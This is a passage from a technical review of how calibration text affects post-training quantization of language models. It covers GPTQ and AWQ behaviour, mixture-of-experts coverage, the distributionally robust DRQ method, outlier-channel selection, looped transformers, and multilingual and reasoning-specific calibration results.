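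Chance is a simpler explanation for small reversals. In LoopQuant's tests, results differed by about 0.02 between 256 and 512 samples, and by up to about 0.02 between random seeds at a fixed size. The variation can be much larger at 2 bits, as Pan and colleagues found when they repeated GPTAQ with different samples. With that much variation, a single run at each size will often produce a curve that rises somewhere.

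Zhang and colleagues report that GLVQ's perplexity rose by 0.01 to 0.03 when calibration text increased from 4 to 8 million tokens, in all 13 comparisons across seven models and two test sets. This reversal is small but too consistent for independent noise, so a shared cause seems more likely. If the models all received the same additional text, a less useful batch could have affected every model. The weaker penalty would also have affected them all.

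A larger calibration set can also make a method fit the source of that text too closely. As more C4 text reduces sampling noise, the quantized weights may suit C4 better and Wikipedia worse. This could explain AF1's result, because its calibration text came from C4 and its test text from WikiText-2. It is a weaker explanation for GLVQ's result, because perplexity rose on both C4 and WikiText-2 even though the calibration text came from RedPajama, which includes both C4 and Wikipedia.

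Overfitting to chance patterns in the calibration set is different from fitting its source too closely. Distinguishing them would require testing each calibration-set size with several samples, keeping the number of updates and the relative strength of any penalty fixed, and measuring the loss on the calibration set, unused text from the same source, and text from elsewhere. Overfitting to chance patterns would widen the gap between the first two losses, while fitting the source too closely would leave that gap small and raise the loss only on text from elsewhere. The published sweeps report perplexity only on standard test sets, which can't distinguish these cases.

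### Experts that see few tokens

The number of input vectors a layer receives from the calibration text also depends on the architecture. In an ordinary model, every layer processes every token once. The looped model Ouro-1.4B runs each token through the same layers four times, so 32 samples give each layer as many input vectors as 128 would in an ordinary model. The four vectors from one token are related, so they provide less information than four independent ones, but the extra vectors may contribute to LoopQuant's stability.

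In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so each expert sees only part of the calibration text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each layer and sends each token to 8 of them. The usual 262,144 calibration tokens therefore give each expert an average of 16,384 tokens (262,144 × 8 / 128). Routers don't distribute tokens evenly, and an expert used a tenth as often as the average gets only about 1,640.

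Each expert in this model contains three linear layers. Two of them take 2,048 inputs, so with 1,640 tokens H is singular and has no information about at least 400 directions. The third takes 768 inputs, so H can have full rank, but it is estimated from only about two tokens per input. This affects most of the model, because the experts hold about 95 percent of its weights.

The following table compares three models, each calibrated on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and sends each token to 2 of them.

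| Layer | Tokens | Inputs | Tokens per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, down-projection | 262,144 | 11,008 | 24 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, average expert, down-projection | 65,536 | 14,336 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average expert, 2,048-input layer | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert used a tenth as often, same layer | 1,638 | 2,048 | 0.8 |

Giving the rarely used expert 24 tokens per input would take about 30 times as much text, or roughly 3,800 sequences. A calibration set large enough for a dense model can therefore be far too small for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size.

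A shortage of calibration tokens could explain Mixtral's 2-bit results, in which GPTQ did much worse than AWQ and improved greatly with a penalty on weight drift. But GPTQ also fails at 2 bits on dense models, so these results don't prove that a shortage was the cause.

AWQ should be affected less, partly because experts in the same layer share some of its scaling factors. These experts all receive their inputs from the same normalization step. To build the division by s into that step, AWQ has to use the same factors for every expert, so it can estimate them from all the tokens that reach the layer. Only the factors for each expert's last linear layer depend on the tokens sent to that expert, and 1,640 independent tokens would still be enough to estimate the average activation size to within about 2 percent.

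An expert rarely used during calibration does little damage if later text uses it just as rarely, but it can do more if later text relies on it heavily. Adding more text from the same source gives every expert more calibration data but leaves the imbalance between them unchanged.

### Getting more data to rare experts

An expert that receives no calibration tokens can cause a worse failure. The code that Frantar and colleagues released for GPTQ sets an input channel's weights to zero if its activations were zero throughout calibration. This is usually harmless in a dense model, because such a channel contributed nothing to the output. But if an expert receives no tokens, all its input channels meet this condition, and the unmodified rule would set all its weights to zero. The expert would then contribute nothing when later tokens are routed to it.

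Quantization software can treat layers that receive too little calibration data separately. GPTQModel, an open-source library, can fall back to round-to-nearest for these layers. This keeps their weights close to the original values, which is reasonable at 4 bits and often at 3. At 2 bits, round-to-nearest does so much damage that the fallback only limits the harm.

LLM Compressor, a library from the vLLM project, can instead send every calibration token through every expert, while still computing the layer's output from only the experts the router chose. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gives each expert all 262,144 tokens, or 128 tokens for each input of its first two linear layers, but takes 16 times as much expert computation. The experts in a layer then receive the same inputs, so they have the same H for those two linear layers.

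However, the router would not have sent most of these tokens to that expert. If an expert specializes in Python code, its correlations now come mainly from other text. The estimate is more precise, but it is based partly on irrelevant tokens. This is clearly worthwhile for an expert with 50 tokens of its own, but less clearly so for one with 50,000. One could also mix the two versions of H, giving more weight to an expert's own tokens when it has many.

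*MoEQuant*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), instead changes the calibration text. It has the model generate its own text, and chooses continuations that are probable and spread the tokens more evenly across experts. It also counts a token more heavily in an expert's calibration when the router gives that expert a larger share of the output. At 4 bits, the method raised DeepSeekMoE-16B's score on the programming test HumanEval by more than 10 points, or at least 17 more correct solutions out of 164.

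*EAQuant*, by Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), also balances the calibration data across experts, but combines this with changes to activation scaling and a step that keeps routing close to the original. The overall improvement from either method therefore doesn't show how much balancing alone contributes. Generated text is also limited because it can reach rare experts only through passages the model is likely to produce, which may differ from the documents that activate those experts in actual use.

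## How unrepresentative text hides weight errors

Even a very large calibration set can't reveal weight errors that matter only for inputs its source leaves out. Suppose one input channel responds mainly to program code, and the calibration text contains none. The channel's mean squared activation might be 0.0001 during calibration and 1 when the model runs on code. A weight error of 1 in this channel would add 0.0001 to the calibration loss and 1 to the loss on code. Any method that minimizes the calibration loss will allow this error if doing so reduces the rest of that loss by more than 0.0001, and a sample a hundred times as large from the same source would lead to the same result.

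GPTQ can itself create weight errors that the calibration text hides. Suppose a quiet channel's activations are a hundredth as large as those of a second channel, which has a mean square of 1, and the two channels have a correlation of 0.9. If rounding raises the second channel's weight by 0.4, GPTQ without damping lowers the quiet channel's weight by 36, because smaller activations need a larger weight change to have the same effect on the output. The usual damping limits this change to 0.71, which reduces the squared output error on the calibration text by only 0.005. If the quiet channel later becomes as active as the second and is no longer correlated with it, the same change adds 0.50 to the error.

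AWQ scales each channel's weights according to the channel's average activation on the calibration text. When α is 0.5, a channel whose average activation is a hundredth of its neighbours' gets a tenth of their scaling factor. If their factor is 1, a weight of 1.2 in that channel is scaled to 0.12 before rounding. On a grid of whole numbers it rounds to 0, an error of 1.2, whereas round-to-nearest would have made it 1, an error of 0.2.

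### When the better rounding becomes the worse one

In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao and colleagues describe a change of text as a change in H. If later text has the second-moment matrix H + Δ, a rounding with weight errors E has the loss

tr(E (H + Δ) Eᵀ) = L + tr(E Δ Eᵀ)

where L is its loss on the calibration text. They place two restrictions on Δ. The first is that Δ is positive semidefinite, which means that the mean squared activation doesn't fall in any direction, a direction being any weighted combination of channels. Adding independent noise to the inputs has this effect. The second is that tr(CΔ) ≤ α. Here α is a budget for the total change (unrelated to AWQ's exponent), and the matrix C sets how much of the budget a change in each direction uses up.

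Now take two roundings, the first with the lower calibration loss, so L₁ < L₂. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the first keeps a loss no higher than the second's under every allowed change exactly when

α (‖E₁u‖² − ‖E₂u‖²) ≤ L₂ − L₁

for every direction u, scaled so that uᵀCu = 1. The right side is the first rounding's lead on the calibration text. The left side is how much of that lead it loses if the whole budget goes into direction u. Checking one direction at a time is enough, because splitting the budget between several directions only averages their effects.

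The same paper constructs a case in which the lead disappears. In one example that fits its construction, a layer has two inputs and one output, the original weights are −0.1 and 1, and the grid values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The calibration inputs are multiples of (1, 0.1) with a mean squared multiplier of 1, plus independent noise with a mean square of 0.001 in each channel.

| Rounded weights | Loss on calibration text | Squared error on the input (0, 1) |
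|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.00101 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.01001 | 0 |

On the input (1, 0.1), the original weights give −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so setting both to zero reproduces the output exactly. This rounding has the lowest calibration loss of all 16 possibilities, but it discards a weight that the grid could have stored exactly and that round-to-nearest would have kept.

GPTQ makes the same mistake here. After rounding −0.1 up to 0, it lowers the second weight from 1 to 0.38 with the usual damping, which rounds to 0. With ten times as much damping, it lowers the weight only to 0.84, which rounds to 1.

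A small change in the inputs can reverse the ranking. The first rounding leads by 0.009, so it loses its lead if the second channel's mean square rises from 0.011 to 0.020. Zhao and colleagues also prove that more calibration text doesn't help in such cases. Once the sample is large enough, exact minimization always selects the same rounding, and its error on the input (0, 1) remains 1.

### Changes that remove energy

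Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover the jump to the input (0, 1), because the first channel's activation drops to zero. The theorem covers only changes that add energy, meaning mean squared activation, whereas a real change of text will usually lower the energy of some channels and raise that of others. It can also change the correlations between channels without changing the energy of any single one. When the correlation fell from 0.9 to zero in the earlier two-weight example, the mean square of the sum of the two inputs fell from 3.8 to 2, while that of their difference rose from 0.2 to 2. GPTQ's corrections are especially vulnerable to this kind of change, which the theorem doesn't cover.

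Considering only added energy affects the ranking of roundings more than the size of their estimated losses. Ignoring the directions that lose energy can only overstate a rounding's loss, so the worst case over added energy is still a valid upper limit if the increases fit the budget. But a rounding that has a lower loss than another under every allowed increase can have a higher loss when the channels where the other has errors lose energy.

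George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization*, prove a limit that holds for any later text. OPTQ is another name for GPTQ. They analyse a version that rounds each weight up or down at random, with the nearer grid value more likely, on a grid without ends. For one row of weights, the expected squared output error is at most

(s²/4) · (d_max / λ) · average of ‖z‖²

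where s is the grid step, z is a later input and λ is the damping. d_max is the largest of the values d_j from the limit on GPTQ's calibration loss, calculated with damping included.

In the two-weight example, d_max/λ is 101 with the usual damping and 2 when λ is 1. If round-to-nearest's errors are unrelated to the inputs, its expected squared error is about s²/12 times the average squared length of z. The guarantee therefore allows an error about 300 times as large with the usual damping and 6 times as large when λ is 1. However, damping that strong doubled GPTQ's perplexity in the 2-bit test by Pan and colleagues. The proof also assumes that no weight is clipped, which is hard to ensure on a grid with four values.

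### Minimizing the worst case

Zhao and colleagues' method, Distributionally Robust Quantization (DRQ), takes a model that another method has already quantized and adjusts its integer codes. It tries to minimize the largest loss that any allowed change could cause, which they show to be

L + α · (largest ‖Eu‖² over all u with uᵀCu = 1)

In the counterexample, suppose C treats all directions alike and α is 0.1. The worst-case loss is 0.102 for the weights 0 and 0 but 0.011 for 0 and 1, so DRQ would choose the second pair.

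DRQ sets C = (1 − β)H + βI, where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. A small β allows quiet channels to change more. When β is 0.005, the same budget allows a channel with a mean square of 0.0001 to gain about 196 times as much energy as one with a mean square of 1. When β is 1, every channel can gain the same amount.

For a single row of weights and β = 1, DRQ's extra term is the sum of the squared weight errors, the same penalty that damping adds. The penalties differ when a layer has many rows. If two rows each have an error of 1 in the same channel, an input of 1 in that channel produces a total squared output error of 2. If the errors are in different channels, no input of length 1 produces a total squared error above 1. Damping penalizes both cases equally, while DRQ penalizes the first twice as much as the second.

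DRQ refines each linear layer as follows, without changing its scales or zero points:

1. Take 512 activation vectors from the calibration text for the search, and two further sets of 256 for checking.
2. Find the direction u in which the current weight errors do the most damage.
3. In each row, score every possible change of one code by its effect on L + α‖Eu‖². Keep the eight best, test them in pairs as well, and select the best single change or pair.
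4. Rank the rows by improvement, and apply the changes to the top 1/32 of the list, the top 1/16 and so on up to the whole list.
5. For each of these versions, find the worst direction again. Accept the one with the lowest worst-case loss, provided that its reconstruction loss has risen by no more than 3 percent for GPTQ, or 1 percent for other methods, on all three sets of vectors.
6. Repeat for up to three rounds.

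Each row can therefore change by at most six codes. For Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, refinement took about six minutes.

### What DRQ gains

Zhao and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2, so C4 perplexity shows how well the weights carry over to another source.

| Model | Base method | Bits | C4 perplexity, before and after DRQ | Accuracy on seven tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 3 | 30.34, 22.11 | 55.8%, 60.2% |
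| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | 3 | 20.80, 20.52 | 61.7%, 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 3 | 15.39, 14.91 | 68.5%, 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPTQ | 2 | 31.77, 27.11 | 48.2%, 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AWQ | 2 | 1.25 million, 1.17 million | 38.0%, 38.0% |

The 3-bit result for Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ fits the theory best. Perplexity fell by 27 percent on C4 but by only 7 percent on WikiText-2, which suggests that DRQ undid part of GPTQ's fit to Wikipedia. For the 70B model at 2 bits, the reductions were closer, at 15 and 10 percent. Its accuracy improved on all seven tests but recovered only about a fifth of the gap to the unquantized model. The refined 70B model still scored below the unquantized 1B model.

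After DRQ, all of the 2-bit AWQ models still had perplexities above 10,000 and accuracies close to chance. DRQ keeps the existing grid and changes only a few codes per row, which can't correct a grid that AWQ's scaling has stretched too far.

These results don't prove that DRQ works by protecting against a change of text. DRQ computes H from only 512 vectors, fewer than the number of inputs in any of these layers, so most directions look quiet because the search sample is small. Its penalty also protects against those sampling gaps. Zhao and colleagues also chose α and β using 64 samples from the Pile, a second source of text that the base methods didn't have. This choice can't explain the whole gain for GPTQ, since 17 of the 20 settings tried on Llama-3.2-3B at 3 bits improved both perplexities and accuracy, compared with 11 of 20 for AWQ.

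Zhao and colleagues also did not compare their method with ordinary damping, the simpler penalty on all weight errors that they used in their paper on weight drift. They ran the same search with α = 0, which made perplexity worse, but without the comparison to damping it is unclear how much the focus on the worst direction adds.

Pan and colleagues tested CMPQ, their direction-dependent damping method, at 2 bits with four calibration samples. Compared with GPTAQ, it improved average WikiText-2 perplexity from 27.5 to 22.5 for Qwen3-8B but worsened it from 14.8 to 17.2 for Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy rose for both models.

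### Parts of the model that the text never activates

When Zhao and colleagues quantized the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B to 3 bits, 67 of its 6,144 experts received no calibration tokens, and another 133 received only one or two. DRQ quantizes the experts that received no tokens with round-to-nearest and does not adjust their weights further.

In a dense model, the calibration text may fail to activate a few channels whose activations occasionally become extremely large. In *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) choose calibration text to avoid this. They run 10,000 candidate sequences through the unquantized model and set a threshold for each layer at six standard deviations above the mean activation. About 3 to 4 percent of channels exceed the threshold on at least one sequence,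 and these are called outlier channels. A calibration set covers an outlier channel if it includes a sequence on which that channel exceeds the threshold.

Each outlier channel's weight is the square of its peak activation divided by the threshold, multiplied by the size of its column in W. The selection method, CoverCal, repeatedly adds the sequence that covers the most weight not yet covered. For example, suppose three channels have weights of 6, 4 and 3. Sequences A and B both activate the first two, and C activates only the third. After picking A, CoverCal picks C because it adds 3 and B adds nothing, even though C covers the least on its own. Finding the best set is a weighted set-cover problem, and this greedy procedure always reaches at least 63 percent of the highest possible coverage.

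Shihab and colleagues quantized LLaMA-3-8B to 4 bits with AWQ, first using a calibration set that missed the three most extreme channels in layer 14, then using the same set plus sequences that activated them. Without the added sequences, the layer's reconstruction error was 4.44, which was 61 percent of the error summed over all layers. With them, it was 0.22. Elsewhere in the model, the added sequences changed the error by only 2 or 3 percent.

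This was a constructed demonstration in one layer, so it shows that three channels can dominate the error but not how often random text misses such channels. The error more likely came from rounding than from clipping. AWQ may have given the three channels small scaling factors, so that their large activations multiplied coarse rounding errors. Shihab and colleagues blame clipping because they think a scale set without the extreme activations is too small for them, but AWQ leaves activations at 16 bits here, so its weight grid can't clip them.

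In ordinary use at 4 bits, CoverCal raised MMLU scores by 1.1 to 1.6 points over random selection with 128 sequences. On LLaMA-3-8B with AWQ, 64 sequences chosen by CoverCal gave an MMLU score of 64.0 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for 256 random sequences. Coverage doesn't fully explain these gains. Choosing the sequences with the most variable activations gave higher MMLU scores than random selection on every model, even though it covered only 10.4 percent of the outlier channels and random selection covered 16.8 percent. Even CoverCal left about three quarters of the total weight uncovered, and the models still worked well, so most missed channels must do little harm at 4 bits.

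Shihab and colleagues ran no tests at 3 or 2 bits. Rounding errors are larger there, so a channel that the calibration text misses could do more damage. However, adding text that covers the channel may not help a 2-bit AWQ model that would collapse with any calibration text.

The problem may also be less common in newer models. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) argues that changes in training have made extreme activations rarer, so that findings from older models such as OPT-6.7B may no longer apply. Shihab and colleagues reply that averages over a whole model can hide a few extreme channels.

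### Looped transformers

Looped transformers allow a cleaner test because the same text can give their repeated layers very different inputs on each pass. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) compared GPTQ calibrated only on the first pass with GPTQ calibrated on all passes.

One of the models, Huginn-3.5B, makes 32 passes. Each pass starts with a linear layer called the adapter, which combines the model's running state with a representation of the prompt and so has 10,560 inputs. The state begins as random noise and contains the results of earlier computation only in later passes.

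Li computed H for the adapter from 50 prompts and counted the directions with more than a thousandth of the energy of the strongest one. The first pass had 43 such directions out of 10,560, while all 32 passes together had 335. With 1,000 prompts, the first-pass count fell to 20. The second pass alone had 259 at the same 2,919 token positions, so the low first-pass count isn't due to a shortage of vectors. The 32 strongest directions of the running state on the first and last passes overlapped by about 0.6 percent, as expected for two random sets of 32 directions in 5,280 dimensions.

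At 4 bits, with groups of 128 weights, first-pass GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest on five of the nine models tested. GPTQ with H summed over all passes beat both methods on all nine. The table shows results for four of these models, along with a 3-bit test of Huginn.

| Model and measure | Bits | Unquantized | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ, first pass | GPTQ, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
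| Huginn-3.5B, GSM8K accuracy | 4 | 34.9% | 27.9% | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| Huginn-3.5B, GSM8K accuracy | 3 | 34.9% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 20.7% |
| Ouro-1.4B, perplexity | 4 | 11.51 | 14.38 | 14.67 | 12.97 |
| LoopFormer, perplexity | 4 | 31.80 | 35.10 | 45.91 | 34.08 |
| Parcae-1.3B, perplexity | 4 | 19.57 | 51.30 | 27.35 | 20.84 |

Using all passes also gives GPTQ 32 times as many activation vectors for Huginn. In the 3-bit test, Li separated the effect of representativeness from that of quantity by spreading the original number of vectors over all 32 passes. Accuracy rose from 5.8 to 17.4 percent, and using all the vectors raised it to 20.7 percent. Almost four fifths of the improvement therefore came from more representative activations, and the rest from having more of them.

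The number of strong directions is only a rough guide to perplexity. In one layer of Ouro-1.4B, the first pass has so much energy that the count stays at 1 even with all four passes covered, yet the model's perplexity improves. Partial coverage can also make perplexity worse. Parcae-1.3B had a perplexity of 99.59 with two of its eight passes covered, far worse than with one, but 20.98 with four.

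The first-pass version of GPTQ is mainly useful as an experiment, because software that records every call to a shared layer would automatically include the later passes. The change from noise to a computed state is also probably much larger than the change between two kinds of text in an ordinary model.

AWQ's perplexity hardly changed in the same kind of test. On Huginn at 4 bits, its WikiText-2 perplexity was 14.66 when calibrated on the first pass and 14.65 when calibrated on either the last pass or all of them, while GPTQ's ranged from 14.89 to 15.36. AWQ sets its scaling factors from average activation sizes. In the adapter, these had a correlation of 0.89 between the first and last passes, although the directions in which the activations varied had changed almost completely. But AWQ also gained little from calibration here, since its perplexity was only 0.06 lower than that of round-to-nearest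 with the same type of grid.

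## What matching the text to language, task or domain changes

GPTQ can do very badly on looped models when calibration misses most of what a layer later receives. Users of ordinary models face milder mismatches. They may calibrate on English web pages and then use the model in Swahili, or calibrate on Wikipedia and then ask for mathematical proofs. Several studies have measured the resulting loss of accuracy by changing the calibration text while keeping the model, method and bit width fixed. Their estimates range from almost nothing to ten points.

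### Swapping one source for another

AWQ reports an early test of matching calibration text to domain, using OPT-6.7B at 3 bits in groups of 128 weights. It calibrates on two very different parts of the Pile, PubMed medical abstracts and Enron e-mails, and measures perplexity on both.

| Calibration text | Test text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
| Enron | PubMed | 34.81 | 33.16 |
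| Enron | Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| PubMed | Enron | 50.41 | 45.07 |

Calibrating on the other source instead of the matching one raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.3 and 4.9 points (7 and 11 percent), but AWQ's by only 0.6 and 0.5 points (2 and 1 percent). The two methods performed about equally well on medical abstracts when both were calibrated on matching text, so GPTQ's disadvantage there came from the mismatch. The test covered a single older model, whose extreme activations may exaggerate the effect.

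Williams and Aletras ran a much larger comparison at 4 bits. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five English sources: C4, RedPajama, RefinedWeb, Wikipedia, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With each set they compressed nine models of 6.7 to 33 billion weights and averaged accuracy over ten tasks. LLaMA-7B quantized with GPTQ averaged 63.1 to 63.3 percent, depending on the source, compared with 64.3 percent before quantization. Accuracy varied about as much between sets from the same source, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The sources differed a little more on Vicuna-7B, from 62.7 percent with news to 63.2 percent with RedPajama.

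The paper nevertheless reports substantial variation, mostly from its pruning experiments. These set half of the weights to zero, which does far more damage than 4-bit rounding. SparseGPT corrects the remaining weights with the inverse of H, as GPTQ does. With this method, LLaMA-7B scored 52.0 percent when calibrated on Wikipedia and 54.0 percent when calibrated on RefinedWeb. Wanda, which uses only the size of each channel's activations, did about as much damage, but its scores ranged only from 52.2 to 52.7 percent. GPTQ and AWQ differ in a similar way. When compression does a lot of damage, a method that relies on correlations depends more on the source of the text than one that relies on activation sizes.

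### Languages

All five of those sources contain mostly English prose. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, tested a larger change by calibrating on other languages. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, in groups of 128 weights, with eight calibration sets of equal size, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia in ten languages. One calibration set was English, four were machine translations into French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, and three were multilingual samples of web pages. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

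| Method and calibration text | English | Swahili | Chinese | isiXhosa | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 7.33 | 6.51 | 9.53 | 69.3 | 15.8 |
| Plain rounding, no text | 8.33 | 7.84 | 11.09 | 84.2 | 19.6 |
| GPTQ, English | 8.30 | 8.73 | 12.24 | 89.3 | 21.6 |
| GPTQ, Chinese | 8.49 | 8.52 | 11.23 | 89.9 | 21.3 |
| GPTQ, isiXhosa | 8.61 | 7.84 | 12.54 | 79.8 | 19.9 |
| GPTQ, Swahili | 9.29 | 9.63 | 15.05 | 95.6 | 24.9 |
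| GPTQ, ten languages equally | 8.18 | 7.22 | 10.79 | 77.4 | 18.1 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the Chinese and isiXhosa columns. The labels here are probably the right ones, because each of the two columns then improves with calibration in its own language.)

When calibrated on English text, GPTQ did slightly better than plain rounding on English and worse in all nine other languages. As in the earlier two-weight example, a correction helps only if enough of the correlation measured in the calibration text also holds in later text. When calibrated on equal parts of all ten languages, GPTQ did better than plain rounding in every one. It also did better in French, Chinese and isiXhosa than when calibrated on each of those languages alone.

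Calibrating on the ten-language set lowered average perplexity by 3.52 points compared with calibrating on English. A third of that drop comes from isiXhosa, because its perplexity is so high. Averaging the percentage changes instead gives a reduction of about 16 percent. Calibrating on one language also helped with related languages. For example, calibrating on isiXhosa lowered perplexity by 12 percent in Zulu and 10 percent in Sotho.

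AWQ's average perplexity ranged only from 14.5 to 15.0 across the eight calibration sets. Calibrating on French, Swahili, Chinese or isiXhosa lowered perplexity in that language by 0.4 to 3.4 percent compared with calibrating on English. AWQ's averages are all lower than the unquantized model's 15.8, which the paper doesn't explain. The AWQ figures may come from a different test setup, so they are safer to compare with each other than with GPTQ's.

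Swahili calibration made GPTQ worse in every language, including Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues think the Swahili text produced a narrow range of activations, which led to clipping, but activations stay at 16 bits here and so are not clipped. The problem seems specific to this calibration set and model. Replacing part of the Swahili text with program code lowered average perplexity from 24.9 to 19.9, and on Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili calibration lowered Swahili perplexity from 14.96 to 13.70.

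Each figure seems to come from one run, and some of the differences look like chance. Replacing part of the ten-language set with code raised the average from 18.1 to 20.2, and replacing part with mathematics raised it to 19.9, but adding both lowered it to 17.9. If sets this similar can differ by two points, the exact ranking means little. The advantage over English is less likely to be chance, because it appears in all ten languages on Llama-3.1-8B and in nine of ten on Qwen2.5-7B. It may come as much from variety as from language, since a set of only program code averaged 19.3, as good as a random sample from 112 languages.

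The gains in accuracy were small. Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ scored 50.5 percent on a multilingual version of MMLU when calibrated on the best multilingual set, compared with 48.9 percent when calibrated on English, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each score. On two other multilingual tests, the best multilingual set improved on English by less than a point, and on one of them the other two multilingual sets gave slightly lower scores than English.

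### Reasoning text, often written by the model itself

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so most of the text they process is their own. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantized the weights of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to 3 bits in groups of 128. They calibrated it either on WikiText-2 or on its own solutions to problems from a mathematics collection.

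| Test | Unquantized | GPTQ, WikiText-2 | GPTQ, own solutions | AWQ, WikiText-2 | AWQ, own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 21.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| MATH-500 | 84.4% | 49.4% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K | 84.6% | 57.5% | 75.7% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 27.3% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
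| Average | 48.7% | 28.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 34.6% |

Calibrating on the model's own solutions instead of Wikipedia recovered almost half of what GPTQ had lost and about a ninth of what AWQ had lost. This put GPTQ ahead of AWQ, which had done better with Wikipedia. Mathematics and programming scores both improved, but science scores fell slightly with both methods.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference between AWQ and GPTQ by comparing activations. The same channels were large on Wikipedia and on reasoning text, so AWQ's channel averages carried over. But the two kinds of text formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the activation vectors, which suggests that the correlations GPTQ uses had changed. The plot is only a rough illustration because it used 128 tokens from each source.

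This result comes from one small model, and the paper doesn't report repeated calibration draws. Suitable text also didn't always prevent large losses with GPTQ. The paper's main results appear to use reasoning text for GPTQ throughout, yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 59.7 percent to 32.7 percent with 3-bit GPTQ, compared with 46.3 percent with 3-bit AWQ.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since the new text was about mathematics and the model had written it. Testing human-written solutions to the same problems would show which change mattered. Generated text might help whatever its subject, because it follows the model's usual phrasing and layout and contains the long passages the model will process when it answers. It also requires no access to private or licensed documents. Chimoto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras in which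 text generated by the model itself often matched or beat real calibration data. But a model that mainly summarizes contracts or medical records mostly processes text written by other people, so its own writing may be a poor substitute.

### Longer sequences

Reasoning models also produce texts much longer than the usual 2,048-token calibration sequence. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the calibration sequences for FlatQuant, an iterative method that transforms weights and activations before rounding them. On the same 1.5B model, average accuracy rose from 32.5 percent with sequences of about 2,000 tokens to 38.4 percent with 4,000 and 43.0 percent with 8,000.

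The result doesn't transfer directly to weight-only quantization, because FlatQuant stored weights, activations and the model's record of earlier tokens (the key-value cache) at 4 bits each. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a few extreme values in that cache, which appear in different channels depending on a token's position. Short sequences don't include the later positions, so they can't show the pattern there. When only the weights are quantized, the cache isn't affected and this problem doesn't arise. The longer sequences also contained more tokens in total if the number of sequences stayed the same.

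There is one small test of weight-only quantization. Jiang and colleagues quantized Gemma-2-9B to 2 bits with OmniQuant, using a single seed. When they raised the sequence length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, average accuracy on five tasks rose from 55.4 to 57.0 percent.

### Adding questions from the tested task families

The most controlled evidence on 2-bit and 3-bit weights comes from the main experiment by Jiang and colleagues, part of which has already appeared in the discussion of collapsed models. They began by looking for the tasks that quantization hurts most. In a trial with SignRound V2 at 2 bits, five models kept on average 78 percent of their original score on MMLU, 84 percent on ARC-Challenge and 86 percent on HellaSwag, but 96 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They then built a calibration set of 208 long documents:

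- 128 documents of general text from the Pile
- 32 documents of MMLU training questions
- 32 documents of training questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science
- 16 documents of HellaSwag training passages

The control was a set of 200 Pile documents. The comparison used the same six models as before, with four random seeds. The table shows how many percentage points the mixture added to average accuracy over ten tasks.

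| Method | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignRound V2, scale search only | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPTQ | −0.44 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| AWQ | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| OmniQuant | +1.78 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| SignRound V2 | +1.83 | +0.36 | +0.01 |
| AQLM | +0.73 | – | – |

The 2-bit models from GPTQ and AWQ had collapsed, so their figures are weak evidence about the effect of the calibration text. SignRound V2 improved at 2 bits on all six models, with gains from 0.54 points (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) to 2.97 points (Phi-3-mini) and a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of 0.91 to 2.75 points. OmniQuant's figure excludes Mistral-7B because that model collapsed. Including it gives a mean gain of 1.20 points, with an interval that extends below zero. AQLM's interval also extends below zero.

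These results don't establish that only iterative methods benefit from matched text. The iterative methods gained at 2 bits, where GPTQ and AWQ no longer work. At 3 bits, where all four methods can be compared, SignRound V2 and OmniQuant together gained only 0.06 points more than GPTQ and AWQ, with an interval from −0.68 to 0.80. The scale search on its own is more informative, because it uses the same text and grid as the full SignRound V2 method but takes only an average per channel from the text. Matching the text didn't improve its results at any bit width.

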